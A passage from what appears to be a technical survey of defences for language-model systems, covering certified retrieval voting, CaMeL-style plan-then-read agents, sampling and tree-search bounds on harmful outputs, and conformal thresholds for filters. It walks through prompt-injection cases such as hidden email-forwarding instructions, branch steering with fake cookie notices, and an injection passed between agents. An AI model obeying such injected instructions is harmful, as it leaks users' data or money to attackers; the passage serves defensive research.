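| Natural Questions, decoding | 57% | 53% | 36% |
| Biographies, keywords (score out of 100) | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |

Ordinary RAG has no certified accuracy. RobustRAG loses little accuracy on short questions, though Mistral-7B lost seven points on RealtimeQA with decoding aggregation. Putting the passages in groups of three removed that loss but left only four groups to vote, so the certified accuracy fell. Performance drops more on biographies because keywords discard most of a paragraph's content. RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long per question as ordinary RAG.

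A certified accuracy of 34% means that for 34 of the 100 test questions, no single passage could keep the correct answer out of the response. For new questions from the same source, the Clopper–Pearson formula puts the certified share at about 26% or more, with 95% confidence. For the other 66 test questions, there is no proof either way. When Xiang and colleagues attacked the same system with prompt injections, its accuracy was 64%, so its worst-case accuracy is between 34% and 64%. Without the defence, the same attack cut accuracy to 1%.

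Certifying a written answer requires the genuine passages and the reference answer. An operator has neither for a new question, so certified accuracy measures performance on a test set and doesn't guarantee any particular answer in deployment. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that a single passage can answer. If a question needs one fact from each of two passages, the model can't answer it from either alone.

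### When the attacker controls many passages

These results all assume that k′ is small. Xiang and colleagues consider this reasonable for web search because an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top results. Certified accuracy is zero when five of the ten passages are hostile, and they point out that even a person couldn't find the right answer from the passages alone once hostile ones outnumber useful ones.

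The assumption is plausible for a question about the highest mountain, which thousands of independent pages answer. It is much weaker for a question about a new product or a little-known person. If only three of the ten passages contain an answer, the best possible vote is 3 to 0, and the 2k′ rule protects it against one hostile passage. The bound is also on the number of hostile passages, not the number of attackers. One person can publish the same false claim on five websites and use search engine optimisation to get all five into the top ten.

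*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) treats a high search rank as evidence that a document is genuine, because two decades of work on search engines have made their top positions hard to manipulate. Xiang and colleagues had ignored rank because attackers can influence it. Like RobustRAG, ReliabilityRAG gets a separate answer from each document. A second model then checks the answers for contradictions, and the system keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another. Ties go to the set with higher-ranked documents. The language model reads the chosen documents together and writes the final answer.

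Keeping whole documents preserves much more information than keeping only keywords. With Llama-3.2-3B and no attack, ReliabilityRAG scored 73 on biographies and RobustRAG scored 56. With a prompt injection in the lowest-ranked of ten documents, they scored 72.1 and 51.9, while ordinary RAG scored 18.5. These scores are measurements, not guarantees, and the theorem behind ReliabilityRAG is harder to use than RobustRAG's.

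If the contradiction detector never makes a mistake, ReliabilityRAG selects exactly the genuine documents whenever they are in the majority. With an imperfect detector, the theorem requires that at most a fifth of the documents are hostile. The probability of selecting a hostile one then shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows, but only once that number is "large enough", and the theorem gives no figure for ten documents. With two hostile documents out of ten, the detector must also wrongly report a contradiction between two genuine answers less than 6.25% of the time. Near that limit, it must miss fewer than about 14% of the contradictions between genuine and hostile answers. Shen and colleagues' detector was about 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% accurate on a deliberately difficult one. Those tests measure something slightly different, but the results suggest the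 conditions are hard to meet.

An attacker can also try to write a document that contradicts none of the others. The detector compares the answers the model gives after reading each document alone, but in the final step the model reads several documents together. A hostile page could lead to the same answer as the others when read alone and still contain an instruction that takes effect only when the model reads several documents together. Such a page would violate Shen and colleagues' assumption that a hostile document's answer will differ from the genuine ones.

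For larger searches, ReliabilityRAG draws 20 random samples of two documents each from the top 50, favouring those ranked higher. The top document appears in about 19% of samples and the bottom one in about 0.1%. Mistral-7B's accuracy on RealtimeQA was 72% both without an attack and with a hostile document in last place, but it fell to 54% when that document ranked first. Favouring higher ranks therefore helps against attackers who can reach only the lower positions, but gives more influence to those who reach the top.

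*PRA-RAG* (2026) certifies a limit on how far poisoned passages can shift the meaning of the combined evidence, though it mainly addresses false content rather than injected instructions. Statistical methods such as C-RAG bound a RAG system's average risk over a distribution of questions.

### Planning before reading

RobustRAG protects answers. Injected instructions can do more harm in an agent, a system in which a language model also uses tools such as email or a bank account, because they can make the agent send private data or money to the attacker. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues present CaMeL, which is designed to address this problem without trying to recognise hostile text.

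Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program that lists the tool calls and the conditions for making them. It never sees the documents.
2. An ordinary piece of software, the interpreter, runs the program and stores whatever the tools return in variables.
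3. When a step involves understanding untrusted text, such as summarising it, a second "quarantined" model does the work. This model has no tools, and its output goes into another variable.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the data in the call against security policies.

Suppose a user asks the agent to email a summary of some meeting notes to Julie. The program opens the notes, has the quarantined model summarise them, and sends the result to Julie. If the notes contain a hidden instruction to email them to Ruth as well, the quarantined model may follow it, but that model can't send email, and the program has no step that emails Ruth.

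For a request u and any untrusted text d, the guarantee is

actions(u, d) ∈ Plan(u)

where Plan(u) is the set of action sequences that the program allows. The argument is short. The planning model doesn't read d, so the program can't depend on it, and the interpreter makes no calls that aren't in the program. This is a worst-case guarantee with no ε. It holds for text of any length, even if every document is hostile, provided the interpreter works correctly and the user's request is trustworthy.

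Untrusted text can still decide which planned branch the program takes. AgentDojo is a benchmark that tests agents on office, banking and travel tasks with injected instructions in the data. One of its tasks asks the agent to book a Paris hotel if the hotel's rating is above 4. An attacker who can falsify the rating can cause the booking, but can't make the agent take an action outside the plan, such as changing the user's password.

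### Permissions attached to data

A fixed plan doesn't protect the details of each action. Another AgentDojo task is to pay a bill using a file that gives the amount and the recipient. The plan allows exactly one payment, but whoever wrote the file decides who receives it.

CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and who may read it. The labels carry over when the program computes one value from another, so a summary of a private document is also private. A policy can forbid the agent from emailing private data to anyone who lacks permission to read it, or from paying an account whose number came from an untrusted file. The second policy would stop the fraud, but it would also stop the agent from paying a genuine bill unless the user confirmed the recipient. This part of the guarantee depends on how good the policies are, and people have to write them for each tool.

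*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents FIDES, a system that uses similar labels but plans one action at a time and hides untrusted tool results from the planner. The paper reports a modest loss of usefulness on AgentDojo.

### AgentDojo results and costs

Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give CaMeL's task completion rate on AgentDojo as 67% and attribute many of the failures to policies that treat all untrusted data as equally risky. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested ten defences in *AutoDojo* and found CaMeL the most effective overall, but it also reduced performance on ordinary tasks more than any other defence for four of the five models.

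Some of that loss comes from the design itself. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list at a web address. The planning model can't write a program for tasks it isn't allowed to read, and if it could read them, anyone able to edit the page could give the agent instructions.

Planning is also difficult when an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planning model prepare for pop-ups, failed clicks and other surprises. The resulting programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches on AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of unrestricted leading models.

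Partial versions of CaMeL may not bring the same benefit. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified shell-command check based on CaMeL's principle and found no measurable improvement in security. This result applies only to that adaptation, which left out the interpreter and the quarantined model.

### Allowed actions with harmful content

The guarantee limits which actions can occur, but the text in those actions can still be false or harmful. In the meeting example, the hidden instruction can make the quarantined model write a false summary, which the agent will send to Julie as planned. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that a drafted email could also contain hidden private data or new injections aimed at the recipients' assistants. Tallam and Miller point out that a summary can repeat an injected instruction to the user, who may follow it.

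Policies on data can block some of these messages by checking where a value came from and who may see it, but they don't verify that a summary is accurate. A RobustRAG vote could help verify accuracy if several independent documents cover the same facts, but this is rarely the case for meeting notes.

For agents that use a screen, even the action can be ambiguous. A click at a given position may accept a cookie notice or open a malicious site, depending on what is there. Foerster and colleagues demonstrated an attack they call branch steering by placing fake cookie notices inside advertisements. The agent's plan included a step to dismiss such notices, so the quarantined model located the fake one and the agent clicked on it. The agent never left its plan, and a policy on clicks would not help because a click's position does not show what it will do. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against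 Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) restricts the web requests an agent may send, but lists as an open problem how to check the meaning of free text inside a permitted request.

Information can also leak through the pattern of permitted actions. Tallam and Miller note that if a program fetches a web page once for each item in a private list, the website's owner can learn the list's length by counting the requests.

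### A machine-checked guarantee against leaks

CaMeL's designers argued that its structure makes it secure, but did not prove this formally. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives proofs, checked with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, for a simplified model of agents that plan before they read untrusted text. The proofs compare the real agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and restrictions but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent counts as secure if, whenever an injection lets an attacker tell two possible values of the user's secrets apart, the attacker could also tell them apart through the reference agent.

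This definition allows intended disclosures. If the user has told the agent to send their calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, an injection that obtains the calendar reveals nothing new unless it also obtains something else, such as a password reset code.

Dongol's main theorem covers a rule that permanently removes every tool an injection could use when the agent first reads untrusted text. Suppose an agent looks up the user's account number and then summarises an email. The email contains an injected instruction to fetch a web address that includes the account number. If the agent loses web access when it opens the email, the request fails. If it loses access later, the request can go through first. The agent can still summarise the email without web access, but under the same rule it couldn't reply to an email after reading it.

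The theorem assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call, that when the model obeys doesn't depend on the secrets, and that the attacker can't observe timing or refused requests. Dongol leaves out attacks that cause harm without leaking anything, such as deleting files, and tools whose replies depend on what the agent sends them, such as a search engine that the attacker runs.

An agent can also satisfy the definition despite a serious leak. Suppose its normal task is to tell a sender whether a guessed PIN is correct, and an injection makes it send the whole PIN. The agent still counts as secure under the basic definition because, for any two PINs, some guess would have distinguished them anyway. Yet one message now reveals what might otherwise take thousands of guesses. Dongol gives a stricter definition for such cases.

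### When another agent gives the orders

CaMeL trusts the user's request completely. If a user pastes text from a malicious page into the request, the planning model reads it and the guarantee no longer helps. This can also happen without user error when one agent delegates work to another.

Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent read the database, a second coordinated the work, and a third sent messages. The database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents followed their plans correctly, but the coordinator included the summary in its written request to the third agent. The third agent's planning model treated the whole request as trusted and wrote a program that sent both the Slack message and the attacker's email.

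Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels, so the receiving planner sees only the instructions. On their extension of AgentDojo to several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. They set no data policies in these tests. Few of the benchmark's attacks exploited the gap between agents, so the 0.2% figure does not show that protecting each agent separately is almost enough. The applicant example shows that an attacker who knows about the gap can exploit it.

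## Bounds from sampling a model's outputs

CaMeL, VALID and the other defences above get their guarantees from components built around the model. A developer may also want a bound for the model alone. The simplest method is to generate many responses with the model, prompt and sampling settings fixed, then count the harmful ones. This requires no access to the model's internals and works for models of any size.

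### How many clean responses a limit takes

Nazeri and colleagues apply the Clopper–Pearson interval to this count to bound the probability that the model responds harmfully to this prompt. At their two-sided 99% level, n responses that are all harmless give an upper limit of about 5.3/n, so ten thousand give about 0.05%. A limit of one in a million takes about 5.3 million harmless responses, or 3 million at the one-sided 95% level. At 128 tokens each, the maximum length in Nazeri and colleagues' experiments, 5.3 million responses to this one prompt total almost 700 million tokens.

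A model can be well below the target rate and still fail this test. If its true rate is one in ten million, there is a 41% chance that at least one of the 5.3 million responses is harmful. A single harmful response raises the limit to 1.4 in a million. The tester can't keep sampling until the result looks good, because the formula assumes the number of responses was chosen in advance.

The limit also applies only to the sampling settings used in the test. When Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model on one prompt, they saw no harmful responses at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0.

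### Searching the tree of possible responses

When harm is too rare to appear in the sample, the lower limit from sampling is zero. Nazeri and colleagues get a positive lower bound by reading the model's token probabilities directly. The possible responses form a tree in which each branch adds one token. If a partial response is harmful and no later text can undo the harm, its whole probability counts towards p. The total over separate partial responses of this kind can't exceed p, however little of the tree the search has covered. This bound needs no confidence level because it doesn't depend on a random sample.

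Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate the arithmetic with a toy example. A user asks for a command that lists files, and a response counts as harmful if it contains a command that deletes files or changes permissions. After a short search, the probabilities are as follows.

| Part of the tree | Probability | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Three complete responses | 0.58 | safe |
| Everything that starts with the deletion command | 0.12 | harmful |
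| Everything that starts with the permissions command | 0.05 | harmful |
| Everything else | 0.25 | not yet known |

The harmful-output probability is at least 0.12 + 0.05 = 17%, whatever the unexplored responses contain.

To guide the search through a real tree, Nazeri and colleagues average the model's internal activations over 64 harmful responses and over 64 harmless ones, and treat the difference as a direction associated with harm. The search favours probable partial responses whose activations point in that direction. If the direction is misleading, the search finds less harm and the bound is weaker but still true.

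The table compares this search with ordinary sampling at temperature 1, with each method allowed to generate 1,000 tokens. The sampling limits hold with 95% confidence. In most of these tests, a response counted as harmful if it contained a word from a short list.

| Request and model | Lower limit, sampling | Upper limit, sampling | Lower bound, tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive ingredients, Phi-4 | 0 | 26.4% | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
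| Explosive ingredients, Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 5.2% | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Best ways to rob a bank, Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 10.2% | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| List of ways to rob a bank, Llama-3.1-8B | 2.4% | 20.7% | 4.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Wi-Fi hacking tools, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.6% | 16.1% | 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

In the first three rows, sampling found no harmful responses, but the search proved that they are possible. Some of these bounds are too small to matter in practice. If a billion people sent the Phi-4 prompt every day, its bound would guarantee only about one harmful response every 120 years.

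The last two rows show why a lower bound can prove danger but not safety, since a tiny bound may only mean that the search missed most of the harmful outputs. For the list of ways to rob a bank, the search proved a rate of at least four in a billion, but ordinary sampling showed that the rate was above 2%.

The search can still help developers find failures. In one experiment, it found a strange opening token that was unlikely but consistently among the model's ten most probable choices. Whenever the response began with that token, the model gave a harmful answer.

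### BEAVER's bounds in both directions

BEAVER, the tool built by Wadhwa and colleagues, adds up the safe responses as well. In the file-listing example, 58% of the probability is known to be safe, so the harmful-output probability is at most 42%. In general,

H ≤ p ≤ H + U

where H is the total probability of the responses found to be harmful and U is the probability of everything unresolved. Both bounds hold with certainty at every point in the search.

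BEAVER always extends the most probable unfinished response. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order can resolve every response above a given probability with fewer runs of the model. To save memory, BEAVER drops very unlikely branches but counts their probability as unresolved, so the bounds remain valid. BEAVER needs the model's token probabilities, which outsiders can get only for open-weight models.

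They call a prompt risky if the probability that it produces a harmful output is provably above 10%, safe if that probability is provably at most 10%, and open otherwise. A "safe" prompt could still produce a harmful response one time in ten.

A much stricter threshold would be impractical to prove, because the upper bound can never be smaller than U, the unresolved probability. Proving a threshold of one in a million, for example, would require U to fall below one in a million. When Qwen3-4B completed computer code with responses of at most 32 tokens, U averaged 39% after about 220 runs of the model per prompt and was still 15% after about 6,100 runs.

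Refusals are hard to certify. Wadhwa and colleagues had Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking reason about requests for toxic text, then used BEAVER to bound the answer that followed each chain of reasoning. In 301 cases the reasoning ended in a decision to refuse, but BEAVER certified only one of the answers as safe. It certified nine as risky and reached no verdict on the other 291. A model can word a refusal in many ways, each with a small probability, and the search has to find enough of them to account for 90% of the total probability.

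Wadhwa and colleagues report that BEAVER certified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method with the same budget. That method adds up the probabilities of the distinct responses it draws, which uses the sample inefficiently. The Clopper–Pearson interval would be a stronger baseline. On the toxicity prompts, Gemma-3-12B's harmful-output probability averaged at least 68%, and BEAVER needed about 595 runs of the model per prompt. Sampling twenty responses takes at most 640 runs, and even if only eight of them were toxic, the Clopper–Pearson lower limit would be 19% at 95% confidence. For harms this common, BEAVER's main advantage is that its bounds are certain, while the interval's hold only at a chosen confidence level.

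### Estimating rarer harm without a guarantee

Developers can estimate much smaller probabilities if they give up the guarantee. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first show why one response per prompt isn't enough. They sent 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose the most probable token. When they randomly sampled 10,000 responses to each request, the model gave at least one harmful response to 74% of the requests. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

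Errors by the judge could account for part of this increase. A judge that wrongly flags one safe response in 10,000, with independent errors, would flag at least one response for 63% of the requests even if every response were safe.

To avoid drawing so many responses, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations, sample n responses from that version, and correct for the change:

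estimate of p = (1/n) × Σ P(y | x) / Q(y | x), summed over the harmful responses y

P is the original model's probability for a response and Q is the unsafe version's. If P is 0.0001 and Q is 0.5 for a particular harmful response, each appearance of that response in samples from the unsafe version counts as P/Q, or 0.0002. About 500 appearances in 1,000 samples then give the correct estimate of 0.0001. In tests, the method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

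The estimate is correct on average, but a single run can be badly wrong if the unsafe version fails in different ways from the original. Suppose the original model also gives a second harmful response with probability 0.001, and the unsafe version gives it only once in a million samples. A run of 1,000 samples will almost certainly miss it and produce an estimate about ten times too low. In the rare run that includes it, the estimate will be about 1. Angell and colleagues reduce this risk by blending the unsafe version with the original, but the results don't show whether a kind of harm is missing. They also checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples, which can't confirm values far below one in 10,000, such as one estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4.

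Their most useful finding for certification is that rewording a request can greatly change the probability of a harmful response. They had another model, Grok-3, reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For a question about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful response was about one in eight million, but for one of the rewordings it was 28%. Even a very tight bound for one prompt therefore gives little reassurance about rewordings of it.

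### Bounds for a distribution of prompts

A tester can cover more than one prompt by defining a distribution of prompts, sampling from it at random and applying the same statistics. Wadhwa and colleagues did this by running BEAVER on 300 prompts per task. In the code task, the model continues a C or C++ file that stops just before a line known to be insecure, and a rule-based detector checks the continuation. A system prompt urges the model to write vulnerable code, for example with the claim that a testing tool needs it. The last two columns give the share of risky prompts, with 95% confidence.

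| Model | Code prompts: risky / safe / open | Risky share, code | Risky share, toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | at least 29.0% | at least 13.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | at least 33.4% | at least 90.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | at least 34.4% | at least 83.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 / 57 / 146 | at least 27.1% | at least 25.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | at least 45.9% | at least 89.5% |

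For every model, at least 27% of the code prompts are thus risky. The true shares could be much higher, because any of the open prompts might be risky. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the 57 prompts certified as safe imply only that the risky share is at most about 85%.

The code distribution is also small, with 4,096 prompts made by combining each of 32 pieces of code with 128 system prompts. At the reported 4.7 seconds per prompt, BEAVER could check all of them in a little over five hours, and the result would not rely on statistical inference.

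Sampling is more useful when the collection is too large to check in full. In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) test whether a model responds differently to two prompts that differ only in a person's gender or race. They put the same random prefix in front of both prompts, check the responses for bias, and repeat this with 50 prefixes. In one distribution, the prefixes are random tokens. In another, each prefix is a known jailbreak with instructions from other jailbreaks inserted at random and a few tokens changed. *Lumos* (2025) expresses a similar construction as a program that samples from a graph of instructions.

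The bounds can depend heavily on the distribution from which prompts are sampled. For Mistral-7B on questions about gender and professions, the average bounds on the probability of unbiased responses were 92% to 100% with random tokens and 22% to 42% with mixed jailbreaks. Even when none of 50 samples shows bias, the lower bound is only 93%.

Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to conversations in *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* For each harmful goal, they wrote 100 related but milder questions, then sampled 50 conversations made up of those questions. In one distribution, they chose the questions at random and sometimes put a jailbreak in front. For cybercrime, the median bounds on the probability of a catastrophic response were 72% to 94% for DeepSeek-R1 and 3% to 21% for Claude Sonnet 4. When they chose each question based on whether the model had refused the previous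 one, the bounds for Claude were higher, at 20% to 47%.

The width of the interval depends only on the number of samples and how many of them are harmful, not on the size of the collection, so 50 samples are enough even though a hundred questions allow about nine billion different five-question conversations. The method therefore takes little compute, but the bound gives no information about any particular conversation.

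Forecasting methods try to predict the worst prompt that a deployed model will meet. Jones, Tong and colleagues proposed one in *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* (2025). As Angell and colleagues describe it, the method uses extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, to extrapolate from a test set to a larger number of prompts. Because measuring each prompt's risk by sampling was expensive, Jones and colleagues used the probability of one fixed harmful output as a substitute. Angell and colleagues replace this substitute with their own estimates. If F(τ) is the share of prompts whose risk is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

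1 − F(τ)ⁿ

For example, if one prompt in a thousand has a risk above 50%, a sample of 5,000 prompts will include at least one such prompt with probability 99.3%. The formula is exact for independent prompts from a fixed distribution, but F is an estimate.

Angell and colleagues found that forecasts from 30% of their reworded requests closely matched the results for the other 70%. This was a fairly easy test because they split the 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests at random, so almost every request had rewordings in both parts. The forecasts might be less accurate for requests about new subjects.

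### An attacker who searches for the worst prompt

A proof that a model is dangerous remains useful when an attacker chooses the prompts. If at least 27% of the prompts in a distribution are risky, someone who tries ten at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one, and a clever search can only improve those odds.

Proofs of safety are much weaker because the attacker doesn't have to draw prompts at random. Suppose the attacker never sends any prompt more than c times as often as the tested distribution D would. Then

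P(harm under attack) ≤ c × P(harm under D)

With c = 10, a certified average of 1% becomes a limit of 10%. But if an attacker always sends the same prompt from a set of 4,096 equally likely ones, c is 4,096 and the limit is 4,096%, which is vacuous because a probability can't exceed 100%. If the attacker's prompt isn't in the set at all, no value of c is large enough.

More sampling doesn't solve this problem. To rule out a single bad prompt among N equally likely ones with 95% confidence, a tester needs about 3N random draws, while checking each prompt once takes only N. There are too many possible 20-token suffixes to do either.

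Chaudhary and colleagues point out that the distribution used for their random-token certificates gives some probability to every jailbreak of the chosen length, including those nobody has discovered. A string found by an automated search such as GCG can therefore be in the distribution and still have almost no effect on the certified average. For this reason, they describe their certificates as covering average behaviour, not the worst case.

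Even a distribution built around a real jailbreak can understate the risk. On statements about racial stereotypes, GPT-3.5 gave unbiased responses 57% of the time when the original jailbreak preceded the prompt. With random variations of that jailbreak, the certified range for the rate of unbiased responses averaged 66% to 88%. The random changes had weakened the attack, so an attacker would do better to use the original.

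A tester can get closer to a real attack by sampling from the attack program itself. Wang and colleagues let a second language model choose each change to a question based on the conversation so far, as long as the tester treats that model as part of a fixed random process. The resulting certificate bounds how often that program succeeds, and an improved program would need a new certificate.

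## Conformal risk control for filters and tool calls

Sampling bounds describe a system whose settings are already fixed, but the operator of a safety filter usually still has to choose the score above which it blocks a prompt. Lowering this cutoff stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless prompts. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) shows how to choose such a setting from labelled examples so that the expected loss on the next example stays below a chosen limit.

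### Choosing a blocking threshold

Take n harmful prompts as the calibration set. Let λ be the filter's strictness, so that a higher λ blocks more. The loss for a prompt is 1 if it gets through at strictness λ and 0 if the filter blocks it, and R̂(λ) is the average loss over the n prompts. For a target α, the operator picks the smallest λ that satisfies

(n/(n+1)) × R̂(λ) + 1/(n+1) ≤ α

The chance that the next harmful prompt gets through is then at most α. The same rule works for any loss between 0 and 1 that never rises as λ increases.

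With n = 999 and α = 1%, the left-hand side is the number of failures plus one, divided by 1,000. The operator therefore picks the least strict setting that lets through at most 9 of the 999 prompts.

This works because the operator's setting is at least as strict as the one they would pick if they could see the next prompt as well as the 999. With all 1,000 prompts, they would pick the least strict setting that lets through at most 10. Since they can't see the last prompt, the rule counts it as a failure in advance and allows only 9 others. Under exchangeability, each of the 1,000 prompts is equally likely to be the last one, so the chance that the last prompt gets through the setting based on all 1,000 is at most 1%. A stricter setting can only lower that chance.

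The rule's guarantee is close to tight. If no two prompts have the same score, the expected miss rate in this example is exactly 1%. However, like the erase-and-check theorem, the rule doesn't limit false alarms.

A small target α requires a large calibration set, because the term 1/(n+1) alone must not exceed α. A target of one in a million requires at least 999,999 harmful prompts, and with exactly that many, the filter must catch every one.

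The last step of the proof fails if a stricter setting can increase the loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct such a loss, for which the rule gives an expected loss close to the maximum, whatever the target. A stricter setting could also increase the loss when a filter sends suspicious prompts to another model for rewriting, because more prompts are rewritten and the model might answer a rewritten prompt that it would have refused in its original form. Pang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Variability*, avoid the problem by counting a loss only when the system releases a bad response, since a stricter gate never releases more. They tested this on factual errors, not attacks. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the proof needs only a weaker property called stability, which means roughly that one extra example barely changes the risk of the chosen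 setting.

### Average and high-probability guarantees

The 1% in the example is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over the next prompt. An operator has only one calibration set, and it may be unrepresentative. If no scores are tied, there is a 46% chance that the chosen setting misses more than 1% of future harmful prompts, and a 5% chance that it misses more than about 1.6%.

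A high-probability guarantee requires the true miss rate to be at most α for all but a small share δ of calibration sets. If the loss never increases as the filter gets stricter, the operator can get this guarantee by applying the Clopper–Pearson limit at each strictness setting. With 999 prompts, α = 1% and δ = 5%, the filter may then miss at most 4 prompts, compared with 9 under conformal risk control. PAC-Bayes bounds for language model judges also give high-probability guarantees.

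*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) uses high-probability bounds to choose a chatbot's system prompt. The method computes an upper bound on the risk of each candidate prompt and keeps the prompts whose bound is below a target. The risk can be an average or a measure of the worst part of the distribution. One experiment tested 20 system prompts on 3,500 user queries and required 95% confidence that at least 92.5% of responses had a toxicity score of 0.05 or less. The prompt with the most helpful answers did not meet this requirement, and the model suggested a way to sabotage a roller coaster when using it. The model refused the same question when it used the prompt that the method selected.

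This limit leaves the other 7.5% of responses unrestricted, which are the ones an attacker would look for. A limit on the average loss of the worst 7.5% would cover them too. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends conformal risk control to such tail averages, though it still requires exchangeable examples and a monotonic loss.

Some filters return only "block" or "allow", so there is no score to set a cutoff on. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* adjusts the filter's instructions instead. Its CRISP method repeatedly rewrites them based on earlier results. This would normally invalidate the statistical guarantee, because each new version depends on the calibration data. CRISP therefore computes a limit from separate training data, then uses the calibration set mainly to check whether that limit is high enough. Each failed check uses up part of the error allowance,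 and the search stops when none is left.

### How much a system must withhold

An operator may care about the error rate among the answers that users actually receive. A system can lower this rate by abstaining, that is, by withholding some answers, but Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, shows that it must withhold a minimum share:

share withheld ≥ (μ − α) / (M − α)

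Here μ is the average loss if the system releases everything, α is the target for released answers, and M is the largest possible loss. The proof splits μ between released and withheld answers. If the system releases a share p of its answers, they contribute at most αp, and the withheld ones contribute at most M(1 − p). These two bounds must add up to at least μ, which limits p.

For a 72-billion-parameter model that extracts names from news text, μ is 0.24. With α = 0.10 and M = 1, the system must withhold at least 0.14/0.90, or 15.6%, of its answers. A 3-billion-parameter model with μ = 0.42 must withhold at least 35.6%. More calibration data can't lower these minimums.

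A system can withhold the minimum share of answers only if its confidence score ranks bad answers below good ones. If 30% of a model's responses to a set of attacks were harmful and the operator wanted at most 1% among those released, the filter would have to withhold at least 29.3% of all responses. An ideal filter would withhold only harmful responses, but a weak one would have to withhold many harmless ones as well.

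In practice the scores were often weak. Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target, with targets of up to 20%. The most powerful of three statistical bounds certified 80 of them, and none of the 80 exceeded its target on test data. The formula also applies to safety filters, but the success rates may differ there, because the tasks were information extraction, question answering and classification, and none involved jailbreaks.

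### Separate limits for the fields of a tool call

An average can also hide a failure that matters much more than the rest. When an agent sends an email, text from an untrusted document may influence the body but should never determine the recipient. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) counts a violation when untrusted text changes a field against the user's intent and the system lets the change through.

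A limit of α on the overall violation rate allows a rate of up to α/p for a type of field that makes up a share p of all fields. In the paper's data, about 12% of fields were "targets", such as recipients and payment accounts, so a 1% overall limit allows violations in up to about 8% of target fields. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of injection attacks on agents, a system with a 10% overall limit had a violation rate of only 2.9%, yet it let through every attacked target field.

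Rahman and colleagues run conformal risk control separately for each type of field. A detector scores each value by how much more it resembles the untrusted text than the user's request. If a value's score is above the threshold for its field type, the system restores a trusted value or blocks the field.

Rare types are a problem because each needs its own calibration examples. Each model had 145 to 531 target fields, enough for a 1% limit, but at most 22 fields for passwords and other credentials. With 22, the lowest possible limit is 1/23, or 4.3%. Rahman and colleagues pooled credentials with targets and commands to certify 1% for the group. This is a smaller version of the original problem, since the group can meet its limit while credentials exceed it.

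The violation rate also depends on how common attacks are. If attackers target only 1% of recipient fields, a system that lets every attack through has a violation rate of only 1%. Rahman and colleagues therefore give a second guarantee, calibrated only on attacked fields, that limits the share of attacks that succeed. It holds regardless of how common attacks are, provided that future attacks resemble those in the calibration set.

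The table shows average results for six models. The task success rates are estimates because Rahman and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs and didn't let the agents continue after a field was blocked. They tested a simplified version of PACT, a system that traces where each argument came from.

| Control | Attack success | Task success, flagged calls rejected | Task success, trusted values restored | Harmless fields changed or blocked |
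|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 35.1% | 35.1% | 0% |
| One overall limit | 6.0% | 27.4% | 35.0% | 16.4% |
| Simplified PACT | 2.1% | 27.2% | 32.3% | 6.6% |
| Separate limits by type | 0.0% | 9.9% | 25.2% | 30.6% |

Separate limits stopped every attack but interfered with nearly a third of harmless fields. They also cover only the values in a call, so an attacker might still influence which tool the agent calls. CaMeL's fixed plan prevents this.

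Rahman and colleagues also froze the thresholds and tested them on eight combinations of new models and attacks. Violations in target fields stayed within a 2% limit in all eight. They don't call this a certificate, because the new fields were not exchangeable with the calibration fields and the theorem no longer applied. Thresholds set by hand for each field type, without conformal calibration, did equally well, so the robustness came from treating field types separately rather than from the conformal guarantee.

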